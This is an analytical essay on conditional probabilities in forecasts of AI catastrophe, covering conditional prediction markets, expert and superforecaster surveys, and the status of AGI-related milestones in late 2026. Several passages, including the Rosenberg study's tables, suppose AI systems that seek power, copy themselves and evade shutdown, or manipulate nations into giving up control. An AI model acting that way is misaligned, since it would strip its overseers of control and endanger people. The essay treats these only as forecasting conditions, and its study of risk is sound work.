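
People who study prediction markets have argued over this distinction for years. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market refunds everyone unless another event happens first, so its price estimates a conditional probability.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a 2022 play-money market that gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Combined with the markets on each event alone, this implied a 5.4% chance if NATO didn't declare one. The traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between aircraft and then to escalation, or that declaring one would show that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would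 take other risks. Both explanations fit the prices, but not declaring a no-fly zone would reduce the risk only if the first is right.

The forecasting platform Metaculus introduced paired conditional forecasts in *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs*. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus hopes such pairs will help people understand the "impact" of events, but the gap of 12 percentage points isn't necessarily caused by Bing's growth. Blunders at Google, for example, could both help Bing and lower Alphabet's value.

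Inferring a conditional probability from two forecasts that move together is even riskier. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) compares the chance that a Democratic candidate named Platner would drop out with the chance that the Democrats would win, and concludes that the candidate was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. As the post acknowledges, this works only if the news that moved the markets affected the party's chances by making withdrawal more or less likely. Forecasts about AI are a harder case because a surprising new model might lead someone to expect AGI sooner and, separately, to think AI harder to control. A rise in both forecasts therefore does not show how much of the added risk comes from AGI arriving sooner.

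Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using conditional markets to make decisions, accepts that they can mislead but considers the problem avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the trouble arises when new information comes out after traders set a price, and someone then uses it to make the decision. An experiment with two coins illustrates this. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer reveals which it is a day before trading closes, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Before the announcement, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although coin B was slightly less likely to land heads. This was sensible because they would get their money back if coin B turned out to be the tails coin.

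AI developers also learn things before they decide. Suppose that 40 of 100 very capable systems would each have an even chance of causing a catastrophe and that the other 60 are harmless. If companies had to release all of them, there would be 20 catastrophes in 100 releases, or 20%. If testing stopped half of the dangerous ones, there would be 10 catastrophes in 80 releases, or 12.5%. The 12.5% is the right estimate if we assume that a company releases such a system, but it is much too low for someone deciding whether to skip the tests, because the risk without them is 20%.

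Hanson's remedies are to let insiders trade, announce the decision time in advance, and include waiting as an option. According to Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information the prices lack. Dynomight is less hopeful, and in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* offers a proof that no payout scheme can always induce traders to bid their true beliefs when low prices cancel the bets. Dynomight favors making some decisions at random, as in a clinical trial.

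None of this helps much with AI catastrophe, because no single body will decide at an announced moment whether HLMI arrives, and its arrival won't be randomized. Estimators can only try to state which common causes they have in mind.

For some purposes, people want a conditional forecast to treat the event as evidence. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One candidate was that, by 2050, developers have to disable or destroy an AI that has been seeking power, at a cost of more than $5 million. Someone who learned of such an incident might well raise their estimate, because it would suggest that AI is hard to control. But the incident could also make people safer by frightening them into taking precautions. P(D|E) would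 then be higher than P(D) even though the event had lowered the risk.

### Deadlines

Adding a deadline makes an event stricter, so the formula also covers deadlines. AGI by 2050 is stricter than AGI by 2070 because the first can't occur without the second. The shorter deadline selects early arrivals, which probably come from faster progress and leave people less time to prepare. Suppose that AGI arriving by 2070 has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and that the risk is 20% if it does and 10% if it arrives later. The estimate should then be 15% given AGI by 2070 and 20% given AGI by 2050. A question without a deadline, like the one about HLMI's long-run impact in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), doesn't favor early arrivals.

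### How the five events relate

The formula applies only to nested events, and most of the five events that recur in published estimates are not nested. HLMI and FAOL come closest to being nested. For each pair, the table gives a future in which only one of the two events occurs. FAOL relates to the other three events much as HLMI does.

| Pair | Only the first occurs | Only the second occurs |
|---|---|---|
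| HLMI and FAOL | Almost impossible | Machines can do every occupation but fail at some task that nobody does for a living |
| HLMI and AGI | Machines can do everything, but no company sells a system that would satisfy the LEAP panel | AI outdoes people at all office work, but robots remain clumsy |
| HLMI and TAI | Governments forbid the use of machines that could do every job | AI greatly speeds up science but can't do most jobs |
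| HLMI and APS systems | Thousands of specialized programs do all the work without any of them planning | A superhuman hacker with plans of its own can't drive a truck |
| AGI and TAI | A government locks its AGI in a laboratory | Automated surveillance remakes society |
| AGI and APS systems | AI does any cognitive work on request but pursues no objectives | A superhuman military strategist can't practice law |
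| TAI and APS systems | Narrow tools transform medicine and industry | People shut the system down before it changes much |

Some of these relations depend on how the terms are defined. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be "for the most part" a less restrictive term than AGI or HLMI. Under his detailed definition it nearly always is, since the ability to do most jobs affordably is enough. HLMI would meet that definition as soon as it arrived, so every scenario with HLMI would also have transformative AI. His rough definition requires an actual transition, so the two events overlap, but either could happen without the other.

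AGI is the hardest of the five to place. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes use the term for an ability to learn tasks, sometimes for an ability to perform them, and sometimes just for something like "the big AI thing". An AI that could learn any job within a month would be an AGI in the first sense even if it could not yet do any job. HLMI implies AGI under Open Philanthropy's definition but not under LEAP's, which also requires a commercial release and a majority vote.

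Carlsmith's premise about APS systems concerns whether people could build them. If machines could do every task better than people, including running companies and planning wars, someone could very probably build a system that planned in pursuit of objectives. HLMI therefore almost implies that APS systems are feasible, but not that any exist.

The events can't all be ranked from weak to strong, because they are demanding in different respects. HLMI requires great breadth, APS systems require planning and an understanding of power, and transformative AI in the rough sense requires an effect on the world. Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI do form a ranking, but only because each definition adds a requirement to the previous one. Expected dates don't rank the events either. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, although HLMI almost guarantees FAOL.

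When two events overlap but neither implies the other, the difference between their figures doesn't show which is stricter. Suppose 30 futures contain both an AGI and an APS system, 20 contain only an APS system and 20 contain only an AGI. Catastrophe occurs in 6 of the first group, 4 of the second and none of the third. The risk is then 10 in 50, or 20%, given an APS system, and 6 in 50, or 12%, given an AGI. The two events are equally likely, and the figures differ because of the futures that the events don't share. A forecaster who published only the 20% and the 12% would leave out how many of those futures there are and how dangerous they might be.

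## Forecasters who answered under more than one condition

Estimates that assume different events usually come from different people, so any gap between them could be due to the events or the people. A few studies avoid this problem. Some asked the same people how likely catastrophe is under several conditions, and others asked each person for both the risk if an event happens and the probability of that event.

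### Slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be under different scenarios for AI in 2030. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

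| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The estimate for 2100 is still five times as high under fast progress as under slow progress. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the two estimates would be nearly equal by then. Many panelists wrote that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which could do lasting harm. They may also have taken slow progress up to 2030 as a sign that AI would stay limited for decades.

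Almost all the extra risk comes from AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total to AI. An AI risk of 2% then implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for everything else. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

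The same change of scenario has a much smaller effect on forecasts of milder harms. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow AI progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, after rapid progress.

The institute's summary of the survey gives catastrophe medians only for experts, and only for the slow and rapid scenarios. The panel also considered a moderate scenario. If its risk lies between the other two, the experts' overall risk by 2100 must be between 2% and 10%. Narrowing that range requires knowing the probability of each scenario.

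### How likely each scenario is

The panel had already answered a question about the scenarios in 2025, but people disagree about what its answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. After criticism, the institute reworded its claim to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

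The blogger titotal explains why a share of panelists isn't a probability. A panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 49 of the 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so this panelist's best answer is the average of 49 and 13, weighted by the probability of each, which is a little over a third of the panel.

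In the example, even someone certain that progress would not be rapid should answer 13 out of 57, or 23%. The published figure could therefore come from panelists who believe rapid progress is impossible but expect that share of their colleagues to misjudge it. Probably few of them reasoned this way, and many may have just given their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster admitted doing.

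The institute defended the question by arguing that counting the panel's votes lets it score the forecasts. It also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more reliable than any one member's, and that the problem had little effect on the report's main findings. The blogger accepts that some questions should be scorable, but would also ask panelists directly how likely each scenario is.

The panel's later answers about AGI suggest that 23% is too high for the rapid scenario as described. The institute's spring survey implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, under a definition of AGI that requires no physical skills. AI that also matches the best humans at physical work, and does so by 2030, should be less likely. But panelists choose the best match from three scenarios, so a world could count as rapid without matching every part of the description.

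The slow scenario also assumes substantial progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In a comment on titotal's post, the reader who first questioned the wording points out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Even slower futures would be closest to the slow scenario, so P(slow) covers futures with weaker AI than the description suggests.

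In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance. The 23% estimate came from a different group, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

The dispute affects the overall risk less than the missing risk estimate for moderate progress does. Suppose the risk by 2100 is 5% if progress is moderate. Treating 23% and 28% as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress leaves 49% for moderate progress, and the overall risk is 0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% = 5.3%. If rapid progress has only a 10% chance and slow progress takes the other 13 points, the overall risk falls to 4.3%. With the original probabilities, changing the risk under moderate progress from 2% to 10% raises the overall risk from 3.8% to 7.8%.

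### Extinction given AGI and given fast growth

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks worked in teams, argued, and revised their forecasts. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so the organizers rewarded people who correctly predicted what other forecasters would say.

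The XPT used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as LEAP. According to Hadshar and the institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The experts' 12% was not conditional on any pace of progress, yet it exceeds the 10% that LEAP's experts gave four years later assuming rapid progress, so the choice of experts can evidently matter more than the condition.

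After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, many participants answered a survey with conditional questions. The survey defined AGI much as the Future Fund did, counting any transformation as profound as replacing human labor. It defined "transformative AI" as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year, whatever the cause. The table combines medians from the survey with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI. Hadshar reports the probabilities of the two events.

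| Question | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming that growth | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming that growth | 3% | 5% |

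Assuming AGI seems to more than quadruple the superforecasters' estimate and triple the experts'. But the conditional questions were about "human extinction" without naming a cause, whereas the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI (or a fall in population below 5,000). In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, the same as their figure assuming AGI. If they took the conditional question literally, then, assuming AGI made no difference to their estimate. People who had just been asked to assume AGI probably had extinction by AI in mind, but the wording doesn't make this certain.

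If they did mean extinction by AI, the law of total probability lets us divide each group's risk between futures with AGI by 2070 and futures without it. For the experts, futures with AGI by 2070 contribute 20% × 6% = 1.2 percentage points of the 2% total. The other 0.8 points come from the remaining 80% of futures, so the risk in those futures is 1%. For the superforecasters, futures with AGI by 2070 contribute 0.13 of the 0.225 points. In both groups, about 40% of the risk comes from futures without AGI by 2070, including those in which it arrives between 2070 and 2100.

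The experts put the risk by 2100 at 6% given AGI and 3% given fast growth. AI that caused fast growth would very likely count as AGI under the survey's broad definition, so nearly all futures with fast growth also have AGI. On the experts' figures, three quarters of the futures with AGI also have fast growth. For the risk given AGI to reach 6%, the other quarter would need a risk of 15%. This higher risk looks like pre-emption, since an AI that killed everyone early would prevent the fast growth, but it could also be noise in the medians of 23 people.

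The survey also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. The same 23 experts gave a median of 5%, although they had given 15% for the same growth by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3% by 2100 and 3.8% by 2070. The estimates for 2100 should have been at least as high, because the deadline is later. Calling the event "transformative AI" apparently made it seem more likely and tripled the experts' P(E). The survey didn't reward accuracy or include discussion, which may be why nobody caught the inconsistency.

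The probabilities given for these events were probably too low. A later Forecasting Research Institute study of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to raise P(E), but not necessarily P(D|E). Going by the superforecasters' answers, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be only 1% even if AGI by 2070 were certain.

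### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument about APS systems. Others later joined them to discuss the questions, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023. The superforecasters also answered questions about AGI, so the study includes their forecasts for two events.

| Question | Median, May 2023 |
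|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% |
| All six of Carlsmith's premises true by 2070 | 1% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 40% |
| Extinction or drastic loss of potential by 2200 from loss of control, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% |

The 6% estimate is six times the 1% estimate, but only the 6% is conditional on AGI. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%, which is still 2.4 times the 1% estimate. Other differences between the questions must account for the remaining gap.

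The end date alone could make the answers differ. Carlsmith's question stops in 2070, while the AGI question allows another 130 years. Superforecasters in the XPT survey, who were partly or wholly different people, gave an estimate three times as high for 2200 as for 2100.

The AGI question also covers any loss of control, not just Carlsmith's power-seeking route, which should make its figure higher. The superforecasters may also have seen the outcomes as different. They gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but some may have counted disempowerment as a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

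The change of event has the opposite effect. The group thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI, so Carlsmith's question covers many futures that the 2.4% excludes. The 2.4% also excludes AGI that arrives after 2070. The superforecasters gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, 20 points higher than by 2070. If those 20 points carried the same 6% risk, the total would be 3.6%.

These conversions are sensitive to the probability of AGI. The XPT's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance a few months earlier. Using that figure would change the 2.4% to 0.8%. The 1% is also uncertain, because the median answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. Multiplying medians is imprecise, and some superforecasters may also have corrected for the bias that Soares described.

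The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what happens after APS systems arrive, because they thought people would probably contain the dangerous ones. Their medians for feasibility, incentives and hard alignment multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But if all three of those conditions hold, their remaining medians multiply to a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

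### Two groups who agree that powerful AI is coming

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether such disagreements would persist after long discussion. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants a median of 31. Members of each group could summarize the other group's arguments well, but the two groups barely converged. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%.

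This study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Disempowerment that left a large population and economy would not count, so its definition is narrower than Carlsmith's.

The groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so disagreement about whether powerful AI would arrive this century does not explain the gap between their risk estimates. Even if all the risk came from futures with such AI, conditioning on it would raise the concerned group's estimate only to about 23% and the skeptics' to about 0.13%, still a ratio of about 170 to 1.

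The groups did disagree about how likely growth above 15% was in some year before 2070, and their answers show how much that disagreement contributed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the risk if such growth occurred and calculated the risk if it didn't. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
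| Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 26% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 19.75% | 0.10% |
| Overall risk from these figures | 22.4% | 0.11% |
| Overall risk using the other group's chance of growth | 19.9% | 0.27% |

The concerned group's risk estimate would fall by only 2.5 points if it adopted the skeptics' 2% chance of fast growth, and the skeptics' estimate would stay below 0.3% if they adopted the concerned group's 43%. Nearly all of the 22-point gap therefore comes from the groups' different estimates of P(D|E) and P(D|not E), not from P(E).

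Fast growth can reassure someone who expects AI to kill people quickly. One concerned participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe to about 25% if they learned of a year of such growth, reasoning that it would mean AGI had arrived without killing everyone that year.

The timing of AI's rise to power may explain much more. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Yet the skeptics expected AI to outperform people at most work by 2100. A risk estimate that assumes only that AI outperforms people at most work therefore means something different to each group.

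The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy on average in that time. This question covers a broader range of outcomes as well as a longer period. Broadening the outcome had already narrowed the gap somewhat in the forecasts for 2100, where the concerned group gave a 32% chance, and the skeptics 1%, that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years. The longer period probably explains much of the remaining convergence, but the thousand-year question also counts widespread unhappiness, so it is hard to say how much.

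Besides timing, the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. The skeptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places.

### Conditions that changed their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events by 2030 that would change the two groups' estimates. The table shows some of these events, with each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

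| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Developers disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 23.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
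| Major powers declare a war that lasts at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The evaluators' finding would raise the skeptics' estimate tenfold but barely change the concerned group's, because the concerned group already expected AI to become dangerous. Whether evaluators would make this finding was one of the best questions for bringing the groups together. But learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, largely because the skeptics gave the finding a 1% chance.

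Conditions about alignment changed the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe far more than conditions about the economy did. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the group's estimate by more than 90%, although the group's own nominees would judge whether the solution worked. Both groups put the chance of such a solution at 5%, but it would not change the skeptics' estimate.

The testing requirement may have made no difference because a new law would be evidence of both lower and higher risk. Testing could make AI safer, but Congress might require it only after AI had alarmed people. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event as evidence about the world instead of isolating its effect, so the answers don't show which policies participants thought would help.

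A scenario that describes safety measures directly can produce a larger change. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the University of Queensland's figures, experts also judged the same 24 risks assuming that people take pragmatic steps to reduce them. The number of risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The five still above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

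Two people who answer the same conditional question may picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. Part of the difference between their conditional estimates would then come from the events they imagined.

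## If the event never occurs, or has already occurred

People can agree about how dangerous AGI would be and still publish very different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if someone builds AGI this century and 1% if nobody does. They disagree only about how likely it is that someone will build it this century.

| | Chance of AGI | Risk from futures with AGI | Risk from futures without AGI | Overall risk |
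|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 18% | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| Ben | 40% | 8% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Carla | 2% | 0.4% | 0.98% | 1.38% |

All three would give the same answer to a survey that told them to assume AGI is built, although Ana's overall risk estimate is 13 times Carla's. About 71% of Carla's risk comes from no-event worlds, the futures in which nobody builds AGI, compared with less than 1% of Ana's. For anyone who puts the risk at 20% with AGI and 1% without it, most of the total risk comes from no-event worlds if the chance of AGI is below 1 in 21.

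Carla therefore needs to think harder about the 1% than about the 20%. Raising the 1% to 3% would more than double her overall risk, to 3.3%, but would raise Ana's only from 18.1% to 18.3%. Few estimators publish a figure for worlds where the event never occurs, so readers who share Carla's doubts about AGI usually lack the number that most affects their overall estimate.

### Why the event might not occur

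The 1% is itself an average over several kinds of future. Carla might imagine 1,000 no-event worlds and sort them by what prevented AGI.

| Why nobody builds AGI | Futures | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| The technology proves too hard | 700 | 2 |
| People halt it | 250 | 3 |
| A war or other disaster stops research | 45 | 0 |
| A less capable AI causes a catastrophe first | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 |

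If the technology proves too hard to build, AI stays fairly limited and most of the remaining danger comes from how people use it. The danger may not be negligible, since LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 even after slow progress.

A halt would probably leave more capable AI in existence than a technical barrier would, because people are most likely to halt development once AI has come close to the threshold or frightened them. The risk then depends on how well the halt holds. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warn that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe. A pause that lapses only delays AGI. If the condition is AGI by 2070 and a pause lasts until 2075, that future counts as a no-event world even if AGI and a catastrophe follow in 2080.

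After a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, the risk from AI may be close to zero, but those futures are not safe. If Carla were estimating catastrophes from any cause, and 20 of the 45 disasters were bad enough to count, her risk for no-event worlds would rise from 1% to 3%. Critch and Krueger add that safe and powerful AI could automate precautions against other catastrophes, help that a world without AGI would not have.

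In cases of pre-emption, a less capable AI causes a catastrophe before the event can occur. These cases make up only 0.5% of Carla's no-event worlds but half of the risk in them. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could threaten extinction without human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, and that superintelligence combines more abilities than a catastrophe requires. They recommend looking instead for "minimum viable existential risks", specific abilities that might be enough alone, such as the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. As a precedent for the power of language, they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one person's influence during a time of unrest. An AI with that kind of influence might be unable to drive a truck or run a laboratory, so it could cause a catastrophe in a world without HLMI or AGI.

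Another of their examples is AI that outperforms the world's top scientists and engineers combined. Such an AI would probably meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so this example adds little to the risk in worlds without transformative AI. It could add more to the risk in worlds without HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do every other kind of work too.

Critch and Krueger also stress how narrow the conditions for human survival are. People need breathable air, liquid water, food and moderate temperatures, while machines can already work in space and on Mars. Each way for AI to ruin those conditions may be unlikely, but there are many, and several AI systems could do it together even if none could alone. Carla therefore has good reason not to put the risk in no-event worlds at zero. She can't use this argument to judge whether 1% is too low, because Critch and Krueger describe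 what is conceivable and give no probabilities.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting organizations often score a probability by its squared error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecast of P(D|E) gets a score only if E occurs. If nobody builds AGI, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI and another who gave 90% both go unscored, and neither learns who was closer.

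Some forecasts can still go unscored when experts are asked about several conditions. LEAP's experts estimated the risk after slow progress and after rapid progress, but the panel will choose only one description of 2030, so at most one of each expert's two forecasts can be scored.

Bets have a similar difficulty. A conditional market might sell a 20-cent contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe follows AGI by 2100. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the market voids the trade and returns the buyer's 20 cents, so people who doubt AGI will arrive in time have little reason to trade.

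For example, a trader who gives AGI a 2% chance might think the contract is worth only 10 cents. Selling it at 20 cents would bring an expected profit of 10 cents if AGI arrives, but only a fifth of a cent after accounting for the 2% chance that it does. The trader would also have to set aside 80 cents until 2100 to cover a possible payout, and that money would earn far more in a savings account. People who think AGI likely would therefore do most of the trading, and the price would mainly reflect their views about the danger.

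People who bet on extinction could not collect if they were right, so the price of that bet would probably be too low even if AGI were certain.

### Asking people who think the event almost impossible

A conditional probability is the chance of both things happening divided by the chance of the condition:

P(D|E) = P(D and E) / P(E)

If P(E) is zero, the formula divides by zero and P(D|E) is undefined. If P(E) is tiny, small errors can change the result a lot. Carla's 20% is 0.4% divided by 2%. Rounding the 0.4% to 0.5% would raise her conditional estimate to 25%, and rounding it to 1% would raise it to 50%.

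Most people don't calculate their answers this way. They try to picture a world with AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible has to give up some other belief to do so. Take a researcher who thinks AGI would require a detailed theory of the brain that is at least a century away. If asked to assume AGI by 2070, the researcher could reasonably imagine that neuroscience advanced unexpectedly fast. Developers might then understand their creation well, and the risk might be 5%. The researcher could just as reasonably imagine that the theory was unnecessary and that developers succeeded by adding computing power. Developers might then understand very little about their creation, and the risk might be 40%.

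The conditional question is still worth asking, preferably along with a question about how the event came to happen. Carla's unconditional estimate of 1.4% makes her look relaxed about AI, and only her conditional answer shows that she agrees with Ana about how dangerous AGI would be. Someone who disagrees with Carla about the chance of AGI can also combine her conditional answer with their own estimate of that chance.

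Events that forecasters consider very unlikely also sometimes happen. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's fastest model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much. An August forecast that assumed this speedup would have been relevant by November, even though it would have seemed almost pointless when it was made.

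### What changes once the event has happened

If E has definitely occurred, P(E) is 100% and the term for worlds without E drops out, so the conditional and unconditional probabilities are the same. But an estimate made before the event averaged over all the ways it might happen, and we now know more about how it happened.

Suppose a forecaster considers 100 futures with AGI. In 40 of them, one company builds it suddenly, and 14 of those end in catastrophe. In the other 60, AGI emerges gradually at several companies, and 6 of those end in catastrophe. The estimate given AGI is therefore 20%. If AGI then emerges gradually, the forecaster should replace the 20% with 6 in 60, or 10%. If 2 of those 6 catastrophes would have happened within five years, and five years pass without one, the estimate should fall again to 4 in 58, or about 7%.

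Lifland and colleagues had to make this kind of adjustment to their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027. They then also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, their estimate for that month. The event stayed the same, but the forecast became slower because the speedup had grown less quickly than in most of the simulated futures that reached 1.7.

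Once an AI exists, people can also examine it directly. In 2020, Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of the time were too limited to pose an existential risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR drew on private data about particular models, whereas someone who answered a survey in 2016 had to imagine what advanced AI would be like.

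### The five events in December 2026

Some of the five events are easier to check than others, and a few definitions would give different answers for the same AI.

| Event | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it | Unmet | AI still fails at many cognitive and physical tasks |
| FAOL | Unmet | Many occupations still need people |
| AGI | Disputed, but unmet under the stricter definitions | People apply very different standards |
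| Transformative AI | Unmet as an effect on the world | No change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| APS systems | Probably possible to build | Current AI comes close to the definition, but nobody has settled whether it qualifies |

### HLMI and full automation of labor

AI now surpasses the best people in parts of mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. AGI Society notes that the proof is still open to independent scrutiny.

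But HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, so a single ordinary failure rules it out. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best models scored an average of 65%. Newer models came out soon afterward, and in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

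METR found similar weaknesses in tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them clearly useful.

AI research is an occupation too, and its automation is incomplete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and the company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's results from November, in which its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research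 tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

Physical work is a further obstacle. The results AGI Society lists for Astra come from areas such as reasoning, computer use and software, not from repairing pipes or caring for patients. HLMI and FAOL both include such work. So does Müller and Bostrom's easier version of HLMI, which requires machines to match a typical person in most professions. That version is closer to being met, but a chatbot that can't do physical work can't do enough professions to meet it.

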